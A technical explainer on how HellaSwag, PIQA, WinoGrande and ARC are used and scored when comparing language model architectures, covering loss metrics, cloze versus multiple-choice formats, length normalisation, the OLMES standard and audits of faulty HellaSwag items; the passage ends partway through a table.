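# HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and ARC as a test suite for comparing language model architectures

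## The four tests and why they are reported beside validation loss

HellaSwag, PIQA, WinoGrande and ARC are multiple-choice tests of everyday knowledge and simple reasoning for language models. Researchers published them between 2018 and 2020, and together they have become a standard part of experiments on model architecture. In these experiments, researchers change a model's structure and train the original and changed versions on the same text. They then report how well each version predicts unseen text and how many test questions it answers correctly.

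### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that does come next. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Chat assistants are trained further to follow instructions, but architecture papers mostly compare base models.

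Researchers test how well a base model predicts text by holding some text back from training and recording the probability the model gives to each token of it. Validation loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, the definition given in the evaluation protocol of the architecture paper *Not All Dimensions Are Equal* (2026).

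Suppose the held-out text is "the dog swam", the tokenizer splits it into three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their mean, 1.39. The perplexity is e to the power 1.39, which is 4. A model that gave equal probability to four possible tokens each time would have the same perplexity.

Both numbers depend on the tokenizer. Take a second model whose tokenizer cuts the same phrase into six pieces, and let it give each piece a probability of 1/2. It has given the whole phrase a probability of 1/64, exactly as the first model did, yet its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity 2. Bits per byte removes the discrepancy. It is the total loss over the text, in base-2 logarithms, divided by the length of the text in bytes. The phrase takes 12 bytes and both models spend 6 bits on it, so both score 0.5.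 For a text of N tokens and B bytes:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}, \qquad \text{bits per byte} = \frac{N L}{B \ln 2}$$

Validation loss also depends on the text used. *Continuum Attention* (2026) reports that one architecture had a loss of 1.02 bits per byte on educational web pages, 1.47 on old books and 3.35 on computer code. A model's loss is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another model's loss on the same text.

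### What a fair comparison holds fixed

An architectural change alters the model's structure while the data and training budget stay fixed. In the Transformer, the standard design, a mechanism called attention lets the prediction at each position draw on all earlier tokens. The Mamba family replaces attention with a layer that compresses earlier tokens into a running state of fixed size. Looped transformers keep attention but pass the text through the same few layers several times. Other changes are smaller, such as a different way of rescaling the numbers between layers.

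A difference in loss reflects the architecture only if everything else matches. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposed standard procedure for such comparisons, requires the new design and its baseline to use the same training data, tokenizer and validation data. It also compares the two at equal training computation.

Tuning is easier to overlook. Every training run has settings, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters), and poor settings can make a design look poor. *Mamba* (2023) retrained an older design called Hyena with an improved recipe, mainly a peak learning rate five times higher, and loss fell sharply. Replacing Hyena's central component with a rival one then made little difference. A reader who saw only the old Hyena results beside those of a well-tuned newer model would have credited the newer architecture with a gain that came mostly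 from training.

"Same size" can also mean equal parameters or equal computation. Either choice is defensible, but they suit different questions. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) matches parameters. One of its variants needs extra parameters in its new layers, so the paper narrows other layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter model by 6.6% to compensate. *LoopFormer* (Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi, 2026) matches computation instead. Its looped model runs three layers eight times, which takes about as much computation as a single pass through 24 layers but needs only three layers' worth of parameters.

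Some published comparisons do not give both models the same budget. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026) compares a new design with a Transformer trained on the same source of text, and states that the Transformer is a reference, not a budget-matched control. The Transformer scores 57.8% on HellaSwag and the new design 30.8%, but without matched budgets nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the architecture.

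### The four tests

Each item in the suite has a context (a question, a goal or an opening passage) and a few answer options, one of which is labelled correct. Base models are poor at following instructions, so researchers usually check which option the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the context, rather than asking it to name an answer.

HellaSwag tests the ability to choose how a short passage continues. The opening example in *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes a woman outdoors chasing a dog that she wants to bathe. In the right ending, she gets the dog wet, then it runs away again. The three wrong endings are machine-written. People get 95.6% of the items right.

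Each PIQA item names a physical task and two proposed ways to do it, which often differ by a word or two. For example, the two choices for making an outdoor pillow are to blow into a tin can and tie it with a rubber band, or to do the same with a trash bag. Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2020) measured human accuracy at 94.9% in *PIQA*.

The task in WinoGrande is to choose which of two nouns fits a blank. For example, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so ___ had less time to get ready for school. The answer is Robert, and changing "less" to "more" makes it Samuel. *WINOGRANDE* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reports that people score 94.0%.

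The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (AI2) made ARC, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, from science questions in school exams for pupils of about 8 to 13. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, split the questions into Challenge and Easy parts. The Challenge part contains the questions that two simple methods, a text search and a count of which words occur together, both got wrong, and the Easy part contains the rest. For example, the Easy part includes a question about which property of air a barometer measures (speed, pressure, humidity or temperature), and the Challenge part includes one about which property of a mineral one can tell by looking (luster, mass, weight or hardness). ARC is unrelated to ARC-AGI, a later set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids.

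The item counts below are for the portions that researchers normally score, as *Voltic* (2026), another architecture paper, lists them.

| Test | What the model has to pick | Options | Chance level | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | the ending of a passage | 4 | 25% | 10,042 |
| PIQA | the workable way to reach a goal | 2 | 50% | 1,838 |
| WinoGrande | the noun that fits the blank | 2 | 50% | 1,267 |
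| ARC-Easy | the answer to a science question | usually 4 | about 25% | 2,376 |
| ARC-Challenge | the answer to a harder science question | usually 4 | about 25% | 1,172 |

Scores on these tests have to be compared with chance, which differs between them. A score of 52% on PIQA is barely better than guessing and so is almost no evidence of learning, while 52% on ARC-Challenge is about twice what guessing would give.

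### How the four came to be reported together

Researchers seem to have designed the four tests separately. They aimed each test at the models of the day, which struggled even after being fine-tuned (trained further on thousands of example questions from the same test). The best model that Zellers and colleagues tried scored 47.3% on HellaSwag, and none of the systems that Clark and colleagues ran on ARC-Challenge did significantly better than guessing.

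GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, changed how people used such tests. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, reports its scores without fine-tuning, in some cases with no worked examples in the prompt (the "zero-shot" setting). GPT-3's zero-shot scores were 81.0% on PIQA, 70.2% on WinoGrande, 68.8% on ARC-Easy and 51.4% on ARC-Challenge. Its zero-shot HellaSwag score was 78.9%, as quoted in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which describes a larger model and groups HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande under commonsense reasoning. Zero-shot testing suited architecture research well because researchers could test a base model as soon as pretraining ended.

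Shared software then made this selection standard. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released an evaluation harness, a program that holds the questions, prompt wording and scoring rule for each test and runs them on any model. By late 2023, *Mamba* reported that most work in its area used the harness. Its main table gives perplexity in one column, followed by LAMBADA (a test of guessing the last word of a passage), HellaSwag, PIQA, the two parts of ARC, WinoGrande and an average. Six months later, *Samba* (2024), which combines Mamba layers with attention, called nearly the same list "typical commonsense reasoning tasks" without explaining the choice further.

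The *Mamba* table also shows a practical reason for reporting test scores. It lists accuracies for every model but leaves perplexity blank for several rivals, because they used a different tokenizer and their perplexities would not be comparable. It lists both measures for Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same data with the same tokenizer as Mamba. At 1.4 billion parameters, Mamba did better on both measures. Its perplexity was 6.80 against Pythia's 7.51, and its accuracy was higher on every test in the suite, by 7.0 points on HellaSwag and by 3.2 to 5.0 points on the others.

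The practice continued in 2026. Lahoti and colleagues compare five architectures at four sizes, reporting perplexity first and then the whole suite. Ciccone and colleagues report perplexity on three collections of text and accuracy on ten tests, including HellaSwag, PIQA, ARC and WinoGrande. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) averages HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, PIQA and WinoGrande into a single number and identifies the exact version of the harness that supplied the questions.

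### Why tests this old are still in use

The suite is no longer useful for measuring the strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, which is level with people, and 96.4% on ARC, according to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024). Open models of moderate size are not far behind. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters got about 92% of HellaSwag right when it could see all the options and name one. Some items are also faulty, so the last few points below 100% don't measure ability, and a one-point difference between two leading models in that range doesn't show which is better.

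Architecture research happens at the other end of the scale. Training a model is expensive, a comparison needs at least two, and so researchers tend to work with models of a few billion parameters or fewer. Those land in the useful middle of the range. The table gives the scores of the smallest and largest plain Transformers from Lahoti and colleagues, together with those of Qwen3-4B, a newer model with four billion parameters, as *Folding Language Models into Themselves* (2026) reports them. (The scoring rule for ARC-Easy differs slightly between the two papers.)

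| Test | Chance level | Transformer, 180 million | Transformer, 1.5 billion | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 39.0% | 60.6% | 67.6% |
| PIQA | 50% | 67.1% | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 51.2% | 58.7% | 65.9% |
| ARC-Easy | about 25% | 59.8% | 74.0% | 78.5% |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25% | 27.9% | 40.4% | 54.3% |

Models with 180 million parameters score barely above chance on WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge. WinoGrande scores can stay near chance in larger models too, if training is short. The Transformer of about a billion parameters that Ciccone and colleagues trained on 25 billion tokens scored 50.4%, about the same as guessing. Scores on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Easy rise above chance much earlier.

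HellaSwag and the other three tests remain in use partly because the alternatives are poor for models of this size. Harder tests would be worse still. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects, has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The 1.8-billion-parameter Transformer in *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* scored 25.3% on it, but 72.7% on PIQA and 71.6% on ARC-Easy. Easy tests can fail as well. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and answering "yes" every time scores 62.2%. *Muir* (2026) leaves it out of its main average because small models assign "yes" and "no" almost equal probability, so a slight shift flips hundreds of answers and moves the score by 5 to 8 points with no relation to validation loss.

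The test scores do not always rank architectures in the same order as validation loss. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best Mamba-3 variant had a perplexity of 10.24 and the Transformer 10.51, a difference in loss of about 0.026. Mamba-3 also won on every test in the suite, by 1.5 to 4.1 points, so the scores may only repeat what the loss already shows. At 180 million parameters, the Transformer had the worst perplexity of the five architectures but the best score on PIQA. Its lead over the lowest scorer was one point, or about 18 of 1,838 questions, which could be luck or could reflect a real ability that an average over all tokens hides.

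## How an answer is scored, and how the scoring changes the result

A one-point lead on PIQA is meaningful only if the researchers scored both models the same way. Switching between scoring methods can change a score by about 17 points on HellaSwag and more than 40 on ARC-Easy.

### Scoring one item in cloze format

Base models are usually scored in cloze format, where the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the context. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), by the developers of EleutherAI's evaluation harness, sets out the calculation in full.

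Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, give an example from ARC-Easy. The question is which material makes up most of Earth's core, and the options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. The context is the question followed by the word "Answer:". The scoring then goes as follows:

1. Append "iron" to the context and run the whole text through the model. A single run gives the probability of every token, given the tokens before it.
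2. Keep the probabilities of the option's own tokens and discard those of the context.
3. Take the logarithm of each and add them up.
4. Do the same for the other three options, and pick the option with the highest total.

Suppose the model gives "iron" a probability of 0.30, "magma" 0.10 and "quartz" 0.01. The tokenizer splits "basalt" into two tokens, and the model gives them 0.02 and 0.90. The total log probabilities are −1.20 for iron, −2.30 for magma, −4.61 for quartz and −4.02 for basalt. Iron has the highest total, so the item counts as correct. The probabilities of the four options don't have to add up to 1, because the model also gives some probability to answers that aren't listed.

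In cloze format, the model never sees the options side by side. Gu and colleagues point out that the format therefore can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above".

For WinoGrande, researchers instead put each noun into the blank and score the words after it. In the example about Robert and Samuel, they compare the probability of "had less time to get ready for school" after "Robert" with its probability after "Samuel". The scored words are identical, so their length can't affect the choice.

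### Correcting for length

On the other tests length does matter. Every extra token adds another negative number to the total, so the raw sum favours short options. Researchers use three corrections. Write $c$ for the context, $a$ for an option made of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$, and $B(a)$ for the option's length in bytes:

$$S_{\text{sum}}(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p(a_i \mid c, a_{<i})$$

$$S_{\text{token}}(a) = \frac{S_{\text{sum}}(a)}{m}, \qquad S_{\text{byte}}(a) = \frac{S_{\text{sum}}(a)}{B(a)}, \qquad S_{\text{PMI}}(a) = S_{\text{sum}}(a) - \ln p(a \mid u)$$

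The per-token mean is the negative of the model's loss on the option's tokens alone. The per-byte mean is the negative of bits per byte, measured in nats instead of bits. The last formula, pointwise mutual information (PMI), subtracts the option's log-probability after a neutral prompt $u$, such as "Answer:" with no question before it. It measures how much the question raised the option's probability.

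These rules can give different answers to the same item, even though the model's probabilities are the same. Say option A has a total of −9.0 over 20 bytes and option B a total of −12.0 over 40 bytes. The model's answer is A by the raw sum but B by the per-byte mean, because −0.30 is higher than −0.45. If the totals without the question are −15.0 for A and −16.0 for B, the question raises A's total by 6.0 and B's by 4.0, so the answer by PMI is A.

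PMI corrects for unusual wording as well as for length. Gu and colleagues give the example of "whirlpool bath", which a model is less likely to produce than "bathtub" whatever the question. Without PMI, a correct answer in unusual words can score lower than a wrong one in common words. PMI requires an extra calculation for each option.

Gu and colleagues ran all four rules on 15 base models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. These are the average accuracies:

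| Test | Raw sum | Per-token mean | Per-character mean | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.5% | 73.0% | 74.5% | 61.2% |
| PIQA | 76.8% | 77.3% | 77.6% | 64.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 77.0% | 76.5% | 78.7% | 70.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7% | 46.4% | 47.3% | 49.0% |

Dividing by length raises the HellaSwag score by 17 points. It raises the PIQA score by less than one, probably because PIQA's two options often differ by only a word or two. PMI lowers the PIQA score by about 13 points, probably because a description of a sensible way to do something is also more probable text on its own, and PMI subtracts that advantage.

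The choice of scoring rule can also change how models compare. With the raw sum, MPT-7B scored 41.7% on ARC-Challenge and Falcon-7B scored 41.6%. With PMI, Falcon-7B led by 49.7% to 45.7%.

For most tests, Gu and colleagues treat the scoring rule that gives the highest scores as the right one, but they also give a counterexample. On the yes-or-no test BoolQ, dividing the sum by the number of characters raises some models' scores only because "yes" is one letter longer than "no", so they use the raw sum there. Averaging also doesn't remove every effect of length. Chizhov and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 1B got 72% of HellaSwag items right when the correct ending was the longest, and 59% otherwise.

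### The harness's two numbers

For most multiple-choice tests, the harness prints two accuracies. The one called acc uses the raw sum, and acc_norm uses the per-byte mean. (Gu and colleagues describe acc_norm as dividing by characters, which comes to the same thing for plain English text.)

Architecture papers, including *Mamba*, usually report acc_norm for HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, and acc for PIQA, ARC-Easy and WinoGrande. The choice for HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge is fairly consistent, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, also used length normalisation for both. Practice varies more on PIQA and ARC-Easy, and Gu and colleagues recommend length normalisation for those two.

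A column headed "HellaSwag" is therefore ambiguous. Pythia-1B, a small Transformer, scored 39.2% by the raw sum and 48.0% by the per-character mean. On PIQA, the per-character mean lowered its score from 70.3% to 68.9%. This 1.4-point drop is small, but it is larger than the one-point PIQA lead that the smallest Transformer had over its lowest-scoring rival.

The harness developers chose bytes over tokens because a per-token mean depends on the tokenizer. Gu and colleagues argue that this dependence doesn't matter here, because the rule only has to rank the options for one model at a time, and that model's tokenizer doesn't change between options. The choice seems to make little difference in practice, since the two means give scores within about two points of each other on every test in the table above.

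### Multiple-choice format, and why small models fail at it

In multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all the options with letters, and the model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. Each letter is a single token, so length normalisation is unnecessary.

Most tokenizers treat an "A" at the start of a line and an "A" after a space as different tokens. Gu and colleagues therefore put a space before each letter in the list of options, so that the letter beside an option is the same token as the letter in the answer.

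They tested all 15 models in both formats. OLMo-1B, from AI2, is about the size of the models in architecture research, and Llama 3 8B is a much stronger model from Meta:

| Test | OLMo-1B, cloze | OLMo-1B, multiple-choice | Llama 3 8B, cloze | Llama 3 8B, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 65.2% | 24.6% | 81.8% | 63.8% |
| PIQA | 74.1% | 50.6% | 81.6% | 77.3% |
| WinoGrande | 59.3% | 51.1% | 76.2% | 61.6% |
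| ARC-Easy | 68.3% | 25.4% | 86.6% | 92.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 38.6% | 25.3% | 57.1% | 79.3% |

OLMo-1B is at chance level on all five tests in multiple-choice format, although its cloze scores show that it has learned a good deal of what they test. To produce the right letter, a model has to identify the right option and connect it with its label, and ordinary text gives little practice at the second step. A model that can't connect options with labels may choose the same letter most of the time. Right answers are spread fairly evenly over the letters, so a model that always chooses B gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

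Biderman and colleagues found an even larger gap in GPT-NeoX-20B, which scored 72.4% on ARC-Easy in cloze format and 26.5% in multiple-choice format. They examined the model's output and attributed the low score to the format, because the model wasn't following the task as the prompt presented it. They say that if multiple-choice format had been standard at the time, they might have concluded that their training data was worthless.

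Models learn the multiple-choice format during training, sometimes late. Gu and colleagues tracked a seven-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B-0424, on MMLU. Its multiple-choice score stayed at chance for roughly the first 400 billion tokens, then overtook its cloze score. Many architecture experiments stop long before 400 billion tokens. Size alone doesn't determine whether a model can handle the format. StableLM2-1.6B scored 69.6% on ARC-Easy in multiple-choice format, while Falcon-7B, with over four times as many parameters, scored 25.3%.

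Unlike on the other tests, even Llama 3 70B, the strongest model in the comparison, did slightly better on HellaSwag and WinoGrande in cloze format. Gu and colleagues suggest that this is because both tests, in that format, require a model to continue a piece of text, exactly as it does in training.

### One model, two formats

The ArchSpace report shows the effect of mixing the formats. Wang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model of the Qwen3.5 design on about 150 billion tokens, then on 10 billion tokens in a second stage called mid-training. They tested the model after each stage.

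The tests came from the evaluation suite for AI2's Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) labels ARC and PIQA as multiple-choice, and HellaSwag and WinoGrande as "RC", or ranked classification, another name for cloze format. The ARC figure combines the Easy and Challenge parts.

| Test | Format | Chance level | After pretraining | After mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
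| ARC | multiple-choice | about 25% | 26.5% | 67.2% |
| PIQA | multiple-choice | 50% | 50.3% | 62.5% |
| HellaSwag | cloze | 25% | 62.8% | 60.4% |
| WinoGrande | cloze | 50% | 73.5% | 74.7% |

The format explains these scores better than the idea that the model understood stories but knew no science, then learned a great deal of science in a short time. *Byte Language Models* (2026), which compares models that read single bytes with ordinary ones, reports that an ordinary one-billion-parameter model scored 60.9% on HellaSwag, close to the Qwen3.5 model's result. In cloze format, that model scored 61.4% on ARC and 75.1% on PIQA. The Qwen3.5 model could probably have done about as well on both after pretraining if Wang and colleagues had used cloze format.

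The same results allow a more direct check, because the Olmo 3 suite includes some question sets in two forms, one where the model writes an answer and one where it picks a letter. On quiz questions from *Jeopardy!*, the multiple-choice score rose from 24.6 to 60.9 during mid-training, while the written score fell from 32.7 to 30.1. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the multiple-choice score rose by 29 points and the written score by 2. The model had learned little about the subjects of these questions but had learned to answer with letters. The mid-training data makes this plausible, since Ettinger and colleagues describe it as long documents combined with a mix that includes question-and-answer data and instructions.

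Some of the gain on ARC may still come from better knowledge or reasoning, since the score for written answers on DROP, which asks questions about a passage, also rose, from 25.9 to 41.0. The Qwen3.5 model's PIQA score of 62.5% after mid-training is well below the 75.1% that the comparable model reached in cloze format, so the Qwen3.5 model may not yet have mastered the format it was tested in.

The scores after pretraining are hard to use for comparing architectures. Wang and colleagues also trained a model of the OLMo3 design, which scored 24.6% on ARC and 50.1% on PIQA. Both designs scored at about chance on those two tests, so the tests couldn't have distinguished them, however different they were. On HellaSwag, in cloze format, their scores differed by about four points.

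Ettinger and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They designed Base Main, the suite that Wang and colleagues used, for decisions about mid-training and full-size pretraining runs. For small experiments they designed Base Easy, which measures a model's bits per byte on the correct answer. That number improves gradually even while a multiple-choice score is still at chance.

The WinoGrande score of 73.5% is high for a model of this size, and it isn't comparable with the WinoGrande scores in most architecture papers. Llama 3.1 8B scores 87.3% on WinoGrande in the Olmo 3 results but 76.6% in those of Gu and colleagues, while its HellaSwag scores in the two differ by only 0.1 points. The model is the same, so the WinoGrande difference of more than 10 points must come from how the test was set up.

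### Attempts at a standard

Differences like these led Gu and colleagues to propose OLMES, the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard. They had found that published ARC-Challenge scores for Falcon-7B ranged from 42.4% to 47.9%, even though every source used cloze format. The sources differed in normalisation and in the number of worked examples in the prompt, from 0 to 25.

OLMES sets these choices for ten tests. It specifies the exact prompt, including five hand-picked worked examples per test. In cloze format, it uses PMI for ARC-Challenge, the per-character mean for HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Easy, and the raw sum for WinoGrande. It also takes a fixed sample of 1,000 items from any test with more than 1,500, so an OLMES score on HellaSwag uses about a tenth of the usual items.

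Small departures from the standard seem to have little effect on scores. Gu and colleagues changed the punctuation and wording of the prompts, swapped three of the five examples, and then did both. Across five models and three tests, the average over all the versions stayed within 1.4 points of the original score. The format and the normalisation rule affect scores much more.

OLMES tests every model in both multiple-choice and cloze formats and keeps the higher score. This rule is sensible for comparing models of very different strengths, but it suits architecture research badly because it can exaggerate the difference between two similar models if only one has learned the multiple-choice format. Under this rule, OLMo-7B scored 40.5% on MMLU and the later OLMo-7B-0424 scored 54.4%, a gap of 14 points. The first score comes from cloze format and the second from multiple-choice. With both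 models in cloze format, the gap is 2 points.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), AI2's report on its next models, keeps the better format, except on tests such as MMLU where all the relevant models do better with letters. AI2's *olmo eval* (2026) is a successor to OLMES for testing a model repeatedly during development. The name OLMES can cause confusion because it refers to both the standard and the software. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with the OLMES software but used only the multiple-choice format for ARC and PIQA. Under the original standard, each model would have kept its cloze score if that was higher.

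The harness is looser, giving each test default settings that users can change. Where practice varies, Biderman and colleagues follow the procedure that people who train language models agree on, if there is one, and otherwise look for an official implementation. They ask researchers to publish their evaluation code or, failing that, the full prompts and scoring details. Citing an earlier paper's set-up is often not enough, because that paper may not describe it fully either.

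### What a paper has to state

For its scores to be comparable with those in other papers, a paper has to state the format and normalisation rule for each test, the number and source of the worked examples, the prompt, the part of the dataset used and the number of items. If it reports a single ARC score, it should say whether that is Easy, Challenge or an average of the two. The name and version of the software cover most of this, provided the paper also gives the exact task settings and any changes.

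A short entry is enough to report the settings, such as "HellaSwag, all 10,042 validation items, cloze format, acc_norm, no worked examples, default harness prompt", followed by the harness version number. The same settings have to apply to every model in the table. A rival model's score copied from another paper reflects that paper's scoring choices, so it is safer to download the model and rerun the tests.

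## HellaSwag: choosing how a short passage continues

Researchers can misread a HellaSwag score even when they all compute it the same way. Zellers and colleagues designed the test to measure common sense about everyday events. Whether it does is a question of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Most doubts about HellaSwag concern the wrong endings, which a language model wrote.

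### SWAG and adversarial filtering

HellaSwag's predecessor was *SWAG* (2018), which Zellers, Bisk and colleagues built from pairs of consecutive video and film captions. The model receives the first caption and the opening words of the second, and has to choose the second caption's ending. In one item, a woman takes a seat at a piano, and the correct ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys.

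The difficulty lies in writing the wrong endings. People who write them leave traces, such as a typical length or favourite words, and a model can learn to spot the traces without understanding the passage. The SWAG researchers therefore had a small language model write 1,023 candidate endings for each context. They chose among these by adversarial filtering, which means keeping the candidates that existing models can't tell from real text:

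1. Start with nine of the candidates for each context.
2. Split the contexts at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In the testing part, find wrong endings that the classifier rates below the real one. For each context, replace two of these easy endings with unused candidates that the classifier rates higher.
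5. Return to step 2 with a new random split, and stop when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls.

The SWAG classifiers used only stylistic features, such as length and word choice. Over the rounds, their accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowd workers then checked the items and removed endings that read as gibberish or seemed better than the real one. People scored 88% on the finished test, while the best models of the time scored under 60%.

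BERT, a language model that Google released later in 2018, soon passed 86%. To find out why, Zellers and colleagues deleted the contexts, and BERT's accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each ending, it still scored 60.4%. BERT had mostly learned to recognise signs of machine-written text that SWAG's simple classifiers had been too weak to filter out.

### From SWAG to HellaSwag

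For HellaSwag, the researchers used better models to write and filter the wrong endings. They had GPT, OpenAI's first model of that name, write the endings and used BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the classifier for filtering. They chose GPT because BERT-Large's accuracy on its endings dropped below 30% with repeated filtering. On SWAG's old endings, BERT-Large's accuracy never dropped below about 75%, however many rounds they ran.

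HellaSwag's contexts came from ActivityNet captions of short video clips and passages from WikiHow how-to articles. Longer WikiHow endings made mistakes easier to detect for both people and classifiers. Filtering reduced BERT-Large's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two and 50% with three. The researchers chose two sentences because people could then recognize the nonsensical endings, while BERT-Large often failed to rule them out.

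The ActivityNet endings were shorter, and at first people got only 60% of those items right. The researchers fixed this with several rounds of human checks. In each round, workers saw the real ending and five machine-written ones. The researchers kept the three wrong endings that workers liked least and replaced the other two. After the last round, they kept the 25,000 ActivityNet contexts and 45,000 WikiHow contexts on which workers most reliably picked the real ending.

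| | People | BERT-Large |
|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet items | 94.0% | 51.7% |
| WikiHow items | 96.5% | 45.0% |
| All items | 95.6% | 47.3% |

The human accuracy figures are based on the majority vote of five workers on 200 items from each source, so one person would probably score lower. *PerCoR* (2025), which introduces a Persian sentence-completion test, gives human accuracy on HellaSwag as 90%.

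Adversarial filtering makes a test hard for models similar to the filter, but the test gets easier as models improve. When Zellers and colleagues filtered WikiHow items with the smaller BERT-Base, BERT-Large scored 63% on them. Extrapolating from 2019 models, they estimated that reaching human accuracy would take a billion GPU hours unless algorithms improved. GPT-4 matched human accuracy four years later. They had advised that once models solved HellaSwag, researchers should build a new dataset in the same format, using the best models then available to write and filter the wrong endings. Researchers comparing architectures still use the 2019 items, whose wrong endings come from a 2018 model.

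### How many items are faulty

For *HellaSwag or HellaBad?* (2023), Edwin Chen of Surge AI, a data-labelling company, had human raters check 300 randomly chosen HellaSwag validation items. They found 107 of them, or 36%, to be faulty. An item was faulty if another ending seemed at least as good as the official one, or if a reader could rule out a wrong ending without reading the context. One of Chen's examples describes men playing lacrosse in a large green field. In the official ending, they are running "side to side of the ield" and trying to score. In an ending that counts as wrong, they are in a field running around playing lacrosse.

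In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, to annotate all 10,042 validation items. In the 2026 revision, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, they used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash instead. Both times, they told the model which ending was officially correct.

| Share of items with | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2026 |
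|---|---|---|
| a nonsensical or implausible distractor | 84.5% | 85.1% |
| language errors in the distractors | 39.4% | 68.6% |
| more than one correct ending | 21.1% | 8.0% |

The 2026 instructions define an implausible distractor as one that is incoherent or garbled regardless of context. An item counts if at least one of its three distractors is implausible. If distractors were implausible independently of one another, a rate of 47% per distractor would be enough for 85% of items to count.

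The results in the other two rows changed a lot when the researchers used a different annotator and different instructions, so those figures are uncertain. Two people also annotated 100 items. On language errors in the distractors, Gemini agreed with each person about 70% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other 73% of the time. On implausible distractors, Gemini agreed with one person on 79% of items and with the other on 47%, while the two people agreed on only 40%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, was −0.24. When asked which other endings fitted equally well, Gemini and each person shared only 3% of their combined choices. The 8.0% figure is therefore weak evidence about how many items have several correct answers.

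Sampling error can't explain the gap between 36% and 85%, because Chen's sample of 300 has a standard error of about 3 points. Chen didn't count language errors as such, which accounts for some of the difference from the 68.6% figure. But Chen's rule about endings that a reader can reject without reading the passage is close to the audit's definition of an implausible distractor, and the results still differ on that measure. This is probably because Chen's raters gave one verdict on a whole item and may have let an odd phrase pass, while the audit's language model checked for a list of specific faults. Neither number is a firm count, since the audit's own two human annotators agreed less often than they would have by chance.

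ActivityNet items look worse than WikiHow items in both studies. Claude marked language errors in the contexts of 95.7% of ActivityNet items and 12.9% of WikiHow items. The 2025 paper attributes this to GPT, but GPT wrote only the wrong endings. The contexts are human captions that break off partway through a sentence, and Claude may have counted the break as an error.

Language errors raise scores when they are in the distractors and lower them when they are in the correct ending. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, got 62% of all items right. It got 65% right where the distractors contained errors, which implies about 55% on the rest, and 52% where the correct ending contained them. Part of a model's HellaSwag score therefore comes from giving correct English a higher probability than broken English.

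Checking items by hand is slow, and researchers have begun to automate it. Chizhov and colleagues offer a tool called BenCheck that runs such checks on multiple-choice tests, and they have also applied it to PIQA and WinoGrande. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, use models to choose which items people should check. They replace the wrong options with city names, which should make the right answer obvious, and send the items that models still get wrong to human reviewers. Some of these items are faulty, while in others the replacement itself caused the mistake.

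### Deleting the context

Some distractors are implausible partly by design, because the human checks kept the wrong endings that people found least plausible. Ridiculous endings didn't weaken the test as long as models couldn't recognise them. They become a problem when a model can reject them without the context, which researchers can measure directly.

Chizhov and colleagues scored ten models in cloze format, once with the normal items and once with the contexts deleted. In ActivityNet items they kept the opening words of the final sentence, such as "He", because the endings don't form sentences without them. In another run they replaced the context with "Lorem ipsum", a placeholder text in dummy Latin. They then compared accuracy and agreement, the share of items where a model's choice stayed the same, right or wrong.

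| Model | With context | Without context | Same choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 1B | 41% | 34% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 42% | 32% | 65% |
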